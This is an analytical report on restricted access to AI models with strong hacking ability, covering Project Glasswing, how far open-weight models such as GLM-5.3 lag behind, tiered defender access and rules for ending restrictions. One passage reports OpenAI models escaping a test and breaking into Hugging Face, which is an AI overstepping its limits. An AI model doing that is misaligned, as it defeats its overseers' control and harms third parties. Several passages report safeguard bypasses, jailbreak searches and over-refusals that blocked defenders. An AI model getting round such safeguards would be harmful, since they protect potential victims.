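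VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knows of attacks on only two of them. It treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful programme could also lead to few recorded attacks, because defenders would find and patch flaws before attackers noticed them. The 442 also exclude most of what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners found in their own products. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and advertises it alongside its criticism.

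### What Mosk's comparison found

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses public records of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026 to study what the partners did with the model. It compares 13 organisations that had early access (the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms. The Chinese firms could not join later because Anthropic's rules had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025.

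The method compares the change in monthly disclosures between the two groups. If one group's disclosures double while the other's stay level, the doubling counts as the model's effect. This is valid only if disclosures in both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

In the six months after the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose by about 150%, so the firms were not just publishing trivial ones. The typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days hardly changed, so the firms were not clearing out old reports either.

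Mosk repeated the comparison in several ways. The table converts the estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | Rise in the Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| With 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| With Chinese and nine Russian firms | 120% |
| With the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | about 90% |
| With Chinese firms, allowing for an earlier upward trend | about 100% |
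| With Chinese firms, allowing for access to Claude Opus 4.6 | about 63% |
| With 26 large non-Chinese firms, until May 2026 | about 40% |
| With Chinese firms, pretending that the launch was in April 2025 | no effect |

The result does not depend on any one company, since the rise remained large whichever Glasswing firm was left out. The estimated rise was about 210% under a method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws. The Russian firms are a weak test of the result because they published only ten flaws in the period.

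The smaller estimates are more informative about the withheld model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two months before Project Glasswing, and Western companies could buy it while Chinese ones could not. Some of the 120% therefore reflects a model that Anthropic had not held back. The 40% estimate avoids this problem because the 26 other firms, which include Oracle, Intel and Adobe, could also use Opus 4.6. It is statistically less certain and covers only the first two months. It may also be too low, because some of those firms could have been among the 40 or more unnamed organisations that got access to Mythos Preview in April.

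Who found the flaws is another reason for caution. The Glasswing firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm each month to about 32. Outside researchers, who could not use Mythos Preview, went from about 18 to 54, a larger absolute increase. Many of them were newcomers, who presumably had access to public AI models. Many other flaws were recorded without a finder, so the firms' own teams may have found a larger share than these figures suggest.

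Mosk also checked whether China had begun to hide more flaws, which would have made the Glasswing firms look better. Chinese law already requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days. But Chinese disclosures rose after the launch, from 157 to 193 a month, and the share published by independent organisations hardly changed. Public records cannot rule out that officials kept some flaws out of every database.

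### Repairs kept pace, and outside researchers moved

Despite the extra work, the Glasswing firms did not take longer to fix flaws. Mosk measured this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which records when it tells a vendor of a flaw and when a fix comes out. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The organisations that package Linux for users also kept up, typically passing on a fix after one day.

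Mosk mostly measured companies with paid security staff, so this finding need not contradict the overload among open-source maintainers. The records also leave out flaws that haven't been fixed yet. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, while Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Many of those may still be unfixed and undisclosed.

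The programme also affected outside researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' products, often for a reward. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who had found at least one flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were no more likely to stop working.

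So a company without Mythos Preview may have benefited from its rivals' access, because experienced researchers turned to its products instead. The effect is small, about one fewer flaw per person every two years even among researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code. Some of the decline may have started before the launch.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, or about two thirds of its earlier level. The number of exploited flaws did not change detectably. Mosk attributes the lower share to an increase in the number of published flaws, and does not conclude that the head start prevented most attacks.

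Suppose companies publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. A better model then helps the companies find and publish another 1,200 flaws that no attacker was using. Attackers still exploit the same 14, so the exploited share falls to 0.6% (14 of 2,200) even though nobody has prevented an attack.

A 120% rise in disclosures could therefore explain more than four fifths of the fall Mosk measured, and the rest is well within the margin of error.

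The share of flaws that attackers were already using also falls because of how flaws are found. Companies often learn of a zero-day by catching someone using it, but when a model finds a flaw by reading code, there is usually no attack to catch. If companies add many flaws found by models to the total, the share will fall even if attackers are as busy as before.

The comparison with China is also weak for this question. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically comes 175 days after a flaw's publication, while for Glasswing firms it comes on the same day. In the main comparison period, Mosk counted only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploited within three months, against 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, the three-month fall was statistically significant, but the one-month fall was not. Mosk calls the decline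 suggestive.

Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws a month within three months of publication. This unchanged number also doesn't show that the programme failed to prevent attacks. Mosk's best estimate is a fall of about a third relative to the 26 firms, but there were so few cases that the results are compatible with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The results also cover only flaws that the firms published by the end of May. Attackers had probably prepared many of their exploits before April, so any benefit from finding flaws first should take longer to appear.

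The evidence is more useful for judging whether publishing so many flaws helped attackers. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks did not clearly rise with it. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited time and choose the most profitable flaws. Time may no longer limit them if AI models can do the work.

Anthropic's choice of partners makes all these results harder to interpret. It picked some of the largest American technology companies, which have big security teams and might have pulled ahead anyway. Some also monitor attacks on their own products, so they help produce the records of exploitation. Mosk's data show when a vendor released a fix but not when users installed it.

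### The effect of keeping the model from everyone else

Mosk's comparison measures the effect of having the model, not the effect of withholding it from others. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on April 7, Microsoft and Mozilla could have found the same flaws at the same time. The restriction gave them the chance to repair those flaws before attackers could use the same model.

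That gain consists of attacks that did not happen, so nobody can count it directly. The AI Security Institute's tests make it plausible that the gain was substantial for small, poorly defended organisations, which an attacker with Mythos Preview might have broken into easily. Epoch AI likewise expected that wide availability would have led to a big increase in successful attacks unless patching became much faster.

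The restriction also hurt defenders outside the programme, who had to look for flaws with weaker models. Whether the benefit outweighed this harm depends on how long attackers lacked a similar model. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have one within 6 to 12 months.

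## How soon did attackers get comparable AI models?

About three months after Anthropic's June forecast, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable to Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run or modify it on their own computers.

Attackers can also misuse closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, but the developer can block their requests and ban them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. It is therefore natural to count a head start as ending when comparable weights are released.

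### How researchers measure the lag

To estimate how far open models lag, researchers give the same tasks to an open model and to older closed ones. They find the closed model with the most similar score and count the months between the two release dates. If an open model released in June does as well as a closed one from February, the lag is four months.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had also used to test Mythos Preview, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

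The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined the results of several sets of tasks, using the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. Using this method, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its ability across all subjects was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

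Epoch AI placed the newer GLM-5.3 on its own index of hacking ability. The table includes this result, from *Open-weight models*, alongside the others.

| Who measured | What they tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
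| CAISI | All subjects, GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, best open models since January 2026 | 4 |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of the network attack and then stalled. AISI has less confidence in this result than in the short-task result, because it has only a few simulated networks. A model may also stall because it plans badly over long periods, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

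The lag also depends on the date it is counted back from. AISI and CAISI counted from the day Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Counting from today's date instead adds a month to the lag for every month without a better open model. If Epoch AI counted its 6 to 7 months from GLM-5.3's announcement in mid-August, the model had only reached the level of the best models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI counted from October 16, when it published the estimate, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of mid-March to mid-April, a period that includes the launch of Mythos Preview on April 7. GLM-5.3 would then have been only four or five months behind when it came out, much like GLM-5.2.

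A model may also do well on a test because it has seen the material before. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models also use memorized material, so it isn't clear how much this changes the lag. But *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train on, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost half.

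That may help explain why CAISI found a longer lag across all subjects than in hacking. Its general tests included an unpublished programming test, on which GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6. Epoch AI instead found a shorter lag in general ability than in hacking. But its general estimate dates from May, and its hacking index relies mostly on exploit writing, the skill in which Mythos Preview had improved most.

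Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Researchers often run them through outside companies, which may not run them properly. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

AISI warned that the lag it had measured could not be used to predict whether open models would match the big improvement in Mythos Preview. In July, a match seemed some way off. British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network attack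 that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, in April.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's paid services, so the delay applied only to the weights. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

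The testers included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them medium to high risk. Axios describes over 1,000 as critical or high, which is more serious.

According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, all the gains over GLM-5.2 came from further training of the same base model, and hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Z.ai announced the two models 59 days apart. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough computing power and suitable training tasks could have tried something similar.

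*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, in late August, while the full model's weights were still due. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) estimated that Flash would run on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000. The full model's test scores don't show how good Flash is at hacking, but anyone could now experiment with it.

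### Was GLM-5.3 as good as Mythos Preview?

The best comparison uses ExploitBench, the test with 41 Chrome flaws. A model starts with a known flaw and earns points for each stage of an attack it completes, from crashing the program to taking it over. CAISI had tested Mythos Preview, and Z.ai published its own scores for GLM-5.3.

| Model | Score in government tests | Score published by Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
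| GLM-5.2 | 21% to 24% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | | 78.0% |

Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are close to the governments' scores, so it is probably fair to compare its 54.4% for GLM-5.3 with the 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, similarly reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance could easily explain.

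On September 29 Anthropic concluded that models as capable as Mythos Preview had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and would significantly strengthen malicious hackers. Simple techniques often got past its safeguards in Anthropic's tests, and people who run the weights themselves can remove such protections altogether. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting such models, so it had an interest in stressing the danger. But on September 17 CAISI had also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

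Irregular's results are less alarming. GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, though that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The company had first seen similar progress in a closed model, GPT-5.2, about eight months earlier.

GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but there is less evidence that it could carry out a long attack as well as Mythos Preview could. Mythos Preview also dated from April, and defenders who could use Mythos 5 by the time GLM-5.3 was released still had a better model than attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3.

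### How long was the head start?

If Z.ai kept to its plan, it published the weights on August 28, 143 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. They were out by September 5 at the latest, since Blanco reports that they had been available for more than a month by October 6. The head start therefore lasted between 143 and 151 days, a little less than the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues recommended based on their game.

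Some of Anthropic's first partners had a longer head start because they had used the model for several weeks before April 7. The organisations Anthropic added on June 2 had a head start of at least 87 days but not much more than three months, and everyone else had none.

The table shows what each delay could accomplish if someone reports the flaw on the first day of the delay and users install the patch at a steady rate, taking the industry average of 63 days.

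| State of the flaw on day 0 | After a 14-day delay | After a 143-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is already out | 22% of users have installed it | All users have installed it |
| The patch takes 14 days | The patch has just come out | All users have installed it |
| The patch takes 90 days | There is no patch | 84% of users have installed it |

Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take an average of 14 days to patch. If installing the patch takes another 63 days, the whole process takes 77. Glasswing's first partners could therefore find such a flaw as late as day 66 and still protect everyone by August 28. An organisation that joined on June 2 had to find it within 10 days.

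Two weeks is too short for most such repairs, but a company that runs its own web service can fix a flaw and be safe the same day. Z.ai's partners could also warn software makers about the worst problems. Z.ai could improve the safeguards on its paid service, though these don't cover the downloadable copies.

Z.ai's two-week delay probably did more good coming after Anthropic's than it would have done alone. By mid-August, Glasswing's partners had been finding flaws for four months, and many of the patches were already on their way to users. At the industry's average pace, 14 more days let another 22% of users install an available patch. If Z.ai had been the first to develop such a model, most of the flaws would still have been undiscovered when the delay began.

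These averages cover only the flaws that were patched. More than eight weeks after the weights came out, 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched.

The head start may also have been shorter for some attackers. By July, four closed models available to the public had completed the simulated network attack. A criminal who could get past their safeguards would not have had to wait for GLM-5.3.

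### What did attackers do with the new models?

According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, but by the end of the month he was reconsidering. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service where programmers store code.

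The wave is poor evidence of what attackers did with open models. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researchers who reported the PHP flaws found them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. The attempted attacks that began on October 17 don't show which AI model, if any, the attackers used.

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The FBI blamed North Korea, and Binance said the attackers had prepared for months, using fake job interviews and hijacking one of its AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* in November that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the others needed no AI. Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor guide to new harm because thefts have long been common in the industry.

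On November 30, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) listed many more recent incidents in *Cybersecurity Monday* as signs of a coming crisis. The list includes breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies. It does not include the name of any AI model that the attackers used. Some of the incidents were not attacks, such as the failed router upgrade that grounded American flights.

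Attackers use freely available AI. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But that was before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

Tests, including Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, have shown that GLM-5.3 can carry out attacks, but no public record shows how much harm people have done with it. There seem to be no public figures for September to December that separate attacks made with open-weight models from other attacks, and Mosk's exploitation data end too early to help.

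The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is safe. When a criminal uses a closed model, the developer may notice and publish a report, as Anthropic did about an espionage campaign that used Claude. Nobody can watch a copy of GLM-5.3 running on a criminal's own computer, and a victim usually sees only the break-in. A sudden collapse of internet security would be obvious without such reports, but a 10% rise in attacks on small firms might go unnoticed.

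### Did skilled attackers need the models?

Some people doubt that the spread of these models matters much, because skilled attackers could find flaws without them. Researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If so, withholding Mythos Preview did little to protect against foreign intelligence agencies, and GLM-5.3 added little to their abilities.

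In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the cybersecurity scholar Lennart Maschmeyer adds that AI may even make the best attackers worse. He argues that AI is bad at the creativity and deception needed to attack important targets, but good at spotting patterns quickly, which defence depends on. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face, which used its own AI agents, detected them almost at once.

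A small firm such as a dental practice has nobody to notice strange actions, even 17,600 of them. Maschmeyer accepts that attackers have an opportunity until defenders adopt AI too, and expects small and medium-sized firms to be the most attractive targets. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries about the same firms for a different reason. Saxe argues that most criminals are not held up by one difficult task such as writing an exploit, so a privately run model that is fairly good at every stage of an attack could help them more than one that is brilliant at writing exploits. If Saxe is right, criminals got such a model when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 70 days after Anthropic's announcement.

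### Open models for defenders

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to the restrictions on Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. It also offered to scan maintainers' code with a GLM model. Project Glasswing had left out most of these defenders. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

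When Hugging Face staff tried to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on Claude models blocked them, so they used GLM-5.2, an open model. Open models are also cheaper, for defenders and criminals alike. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

Attackers got GLM-5.3's weights on the same day as defenders outside Glasswing. In Landolt and colleagues' game, upgrading both sides equally hardly helped the defender. GLM-5.3 also improved most at writing exploits, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do.

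## Who should get access first, and when should the restriction end?

By June 2026 Anthropic had given about 200 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, while other defenders had to use weaker or more restricted models. Any developer planning a staged release must decide who gets access, which abilities to unlock, what safeguards to apply and what will end each stage.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version. Anyone could download that version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about twelve times as many as the smallest. Between stages, OpenAI watched for misuse and let a few outside researchers study the larger versions. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and its detector could recognise about 95% of the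 full model's text.

It is unclear from those nine months whether the caution was necessary, because the lack of misuse could mean either that the staged release worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The two Brown University students had also published their copy of the full model in August, so for at least the last two months OpenAI was withholding something people could largely get elsewhere.

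When a developer releases a model in stages by size, the public gets each version all at once, so most defenders get no head start. In 2026, developers instead gave some people access before others.

### Access is only part of what defenders need

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed this approach in May 2025 under the name "differential access". It aims to widen the gap between what defenders and attackers can do with AI. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three schemes. Under "promote access", which suits lower-risk abilities, the developer makes the tool widely available and encourages important defenders to adopt it. Under "manage access", the developer controls who gets a riskier ability and gives some defenders priority. Under "deny by default", only selected defenders get the most dangerous abilities.

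A developer could use all three approaches at once. It might give everyone a tool that lists a company's outdated programs, give vetted security teams one that finds new flaws, and let only a few organisations use one that writes complete exploits. Even the strictest approach, "deny by default", gives some defenders access. Project Glasswing began close to that approach, and Anthropic has since moved towards "manage access".

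Ee and Kraprayoon, who also worked on the IAPS report, later argued in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that a model alone does little for many defenders. A hospital, for example, also needs money and staff who can supervise the tool and fit it into existing systems without disrupting care. They compare a restriction without such help to China's strict Covid-19 lockdowns, which kept the virus out for two years. Too few vulnerable old people got vaccinated during that time, and many died when the lockdowns ended.

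Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install the tools. They suggest that a government could start either with companies that protect many others, such as cloud providers, or with organisations whose failure would do the most damage, such as water utilities. Helping a cloud provider may protect thousands of customers at once but do nothing for the old control equipment at a water plant.

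Project Glasswing's results support their argument. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Yet in October Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not reduced the risk enough, and announced a programme that sends engineers as well as models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks.

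### One model, two sets of permissions

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, which came without the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic explained that separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. This switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

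A week earlier, Anthropic was still saying that no developer it knew of had good enough safeguards, because it was hard to make them both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards are strong partly because they are imprecise, and Anthropic admitted that they would block some harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats the safeguards, and found none. However, the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

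With Fable 5, the public got most of the model's abilities, but not the ones that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, so the restriction had not ended for defenders who needed those abilities.

In October Anthropic replaced its earlier arrangements with three levels of access. The table compares these levels with the two in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. The details come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

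| Access | Who can apply | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Public Claude models | No application needed | Review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Investigate break-ins, analyse malicious software, check whether flaws are real |
| Anthropic's Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Attack systems with the owner's permission to test them, and write exploits |
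| Anthropic's Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Find flaws, review code, investigate break-ins, check patches |
| Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Do advanced research on flaws, confirm that exploits work, test security |

Anthropic's public models block most other security work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October, a volunteer maintainer has been able to apply for the newest Mythos model with a paid subscription and a government photo ID, because all three restricted levels include it. Anthropic aims to answer these applications within two days. For Red Team Access, it asks for evidence such as a testing accreditation and aims to answer in two weeks, though reviews are taking longer. It reviews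 applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. No level permits extortion, mass destruction of data or attacks that knock services offline.

OpenAI restricts its models by filtering requests and by training the models to refuse some of them. Daybreak Blue removes only the filters. OpenAI tested how often its August models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time with the filters and 2.0% of the time without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained for security work and offered through Daybreak Red, did so 95% of the time. The test did not cover ordinary defensive work, where Daybreak Blue may still help a good deal.

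GPT-6 Cyber followed on November 5. OpenAI gave it first to a small group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to let in the rest over the following weeks, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Researchers had used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. The later customers also need OpenAI's approval, so the first stage serves more to test the model and its safeguards than to allow time for repairs. A few weeks would be far too short to repair that many flaws before a public release.

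OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict what users are allowed to do with a model at least as much as how capable a model they can use. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on two of OpenAI's own security tests. Similarly, *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two hacking tests when Anthropic turned off Opus 5.5's safeguards. Defenders' head start therefore depends heavily on the safeguards, because a criminal who can reliably get past them doesn't need to wait for a rival model.

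### The case for wide access

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that restrictions make people much less safe because defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software, so they can search it for flaws before release, when attackers cannot yet access it.

Saxe also thinks that defenders have more to gain. Skilled teams of attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so a better model helps them little. Defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt anything that helps. He points out that AI has been able to write convincing fraudulent messages for several years without transforming crime.

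Open-weight models strengthen this argument. Suppose 10,000 organisations would use a new model to repair their systems and 100 criminal groups would use it for attacks, but 80 of those groups already run an open model that is nearly as good. A developer that admits only 200 of the organisations shuts out the other 9,800 to slow down 20 criminal groups. If it opened access, it could monitor those 20 on its service and ban them, whereas nobody can monitor the 80 running the open model.

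That monitoring is central to Saxe's proposal. He wants developers to offer closed models widely, look for abuse and respond quickly. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, even though attackers could use them. He fears that otherwise much of the democratic world will let models under Chinese influence run commands on its servers.

The people a developer leaves out often have the fewest alternatives. Z.ai made this complaint on behalf of small security teams, and Madhavapeddy on behalf of OCaml's maintainers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders who could use the leading models also met frequent refusals.

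Whole countries can be left out too. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes European governments asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Chinese and Russian companies had no early access, and Mosk's comparison suggests that the gap in security between countries has widened as a result. The American government also influences who gets access. It reportedly resisted an early plan to admit 70 more organisations to Glasswing, and it later put export controls on Mythos 5. When it lifted them, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations.

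Just Security expects many of those without early access to move their systems to the few large companies that have it. This could make their systems safer, since these companies have good security teams, but a failure at one of these companies would then affect many more people.

Developers also profit from choosing who gets access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were considering selling shares to the public. OpenAI released four security models in 2026 and hired a head of sales from the security software industry. Shao cites a forecast that spending on AI security products would nearly double that year to $51.3 billion.

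A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising it, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because they can't use the model. But Anthropic did not charge extra for exclusivity in June, when Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5 and less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Exclusive access can still bring in large contracts and good publicity, so the price doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

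### Do more defenders mean a better defence?

Saxe counts defenders, but they also have far more systems to cover than attackers do. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, warns that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI for every system they own, while attackers can choose a few targets. Suppose a thorough search for vulnerabilities costs $1,000 per system. A hospital group with 400 systems would spend $400,000 searching them all, while a criminal could search four of them for $4,000. Defenders may therefore have more computing power in total but less for each system.

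The cost argument is weaker for software that many organisations share. One search of Linux and one set of patches can protect millions of users, so wide access should help defenders most with shared software, provided that maintainers can handle the reports. It should help least with an organisation's own mix of old systems, because nobody else will search those on its behalf.

CNAS also points out that attackers can tolerate more mistakes. A criminal whose AI agent crashes a victim's computer can try another victim, but a hospital can't let an agent install patches that might crash its own machines. People have to check the agent's work, which slows defenders down even when both sides have the same model.

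Saxe accepts that the result depends on who adopts the models and how fast. The slow pace of patching is discouraging, but wide access would still help the companies and researchers ready to use it, and they could repair products that slower organisations depend on.

The point about open models is harder to answer, and it became stronger when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about two months after Saxe wrote. Before a comparable open model exists, a restriction can still delay attackers by a few months, which is all most supporters claim. Once attackers can download such a model, the restriction mainly holds back criminals who can't run the open model and defenders who can't get approval to use the restricted one.

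Anthropic's new levels partly address the complaint about volunteers. A maintainer no longer needs an invitation, but does need a subscription, identity documents and, from December 15, a phishing-resistant login method. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved users by mistake. The levels do much less for people in excluded countries, who can't become eligible by supplying more documents.

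The dispute is partly about when to check people. Saxe would give people access and remove those who misuse the model, while Anthropic and OpenAI check people before giving them access. For ordinary defensive work, a two-day check is a minor inconvenience for an honest user and makes it harder for a banned criminal to return under another name. A check that takes weeks is much harder to justify if attackers already have a similar model.

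### Three rules for ending a restriction

Anthropic said in April that it would release Mythos-level abilities widely once its safeguards were strong enough. It set no date, and it judges for itself whether the condition is met. A developer could instead commit to ending the restriction on a fixed date, when a target share of systems is protected, or when a comparable rival model arrives. These rules can lead to very different end dates.

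Suppose 1,000 systems need protection. The developer's partners look after 800 of them and can protect five a day with the new model, so they finish on day 160. Other organisations run the remaining 200. They can't start without the model, but once they have it they can also protect five a day, so they need 40 days. On day 120 attackers get a comparable model from a rival that does not supply these organisations.

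The table measures exposure in system-days. One system that stays unprotected for one day while attackers can strike adds one system-day.

| The restriction ends when | Day it ends | Day the last system is safe | Exposure in system-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival model arrives | 120 | 160 | 8,000 |
| 80% of systems are protected | 160 | 200 | 16,000 |
| A fixed date arrives | 180 | 220 | 20,000 |
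| 90% of systems are protected | Never | Never | No limit |

On day 120 the partners still have 200 systems to protect. They finish over the next 40 days, so these systems are exposed for 20 days on average, which adds 4,000 system-days under every rule. The outside organisations account for the rest of the exposure, which is also 4,000 system-days if the restriction ends on day 120. Under the fixed date they first wait 60 days with all their 200 systems exposed, which adds 12,000 more.

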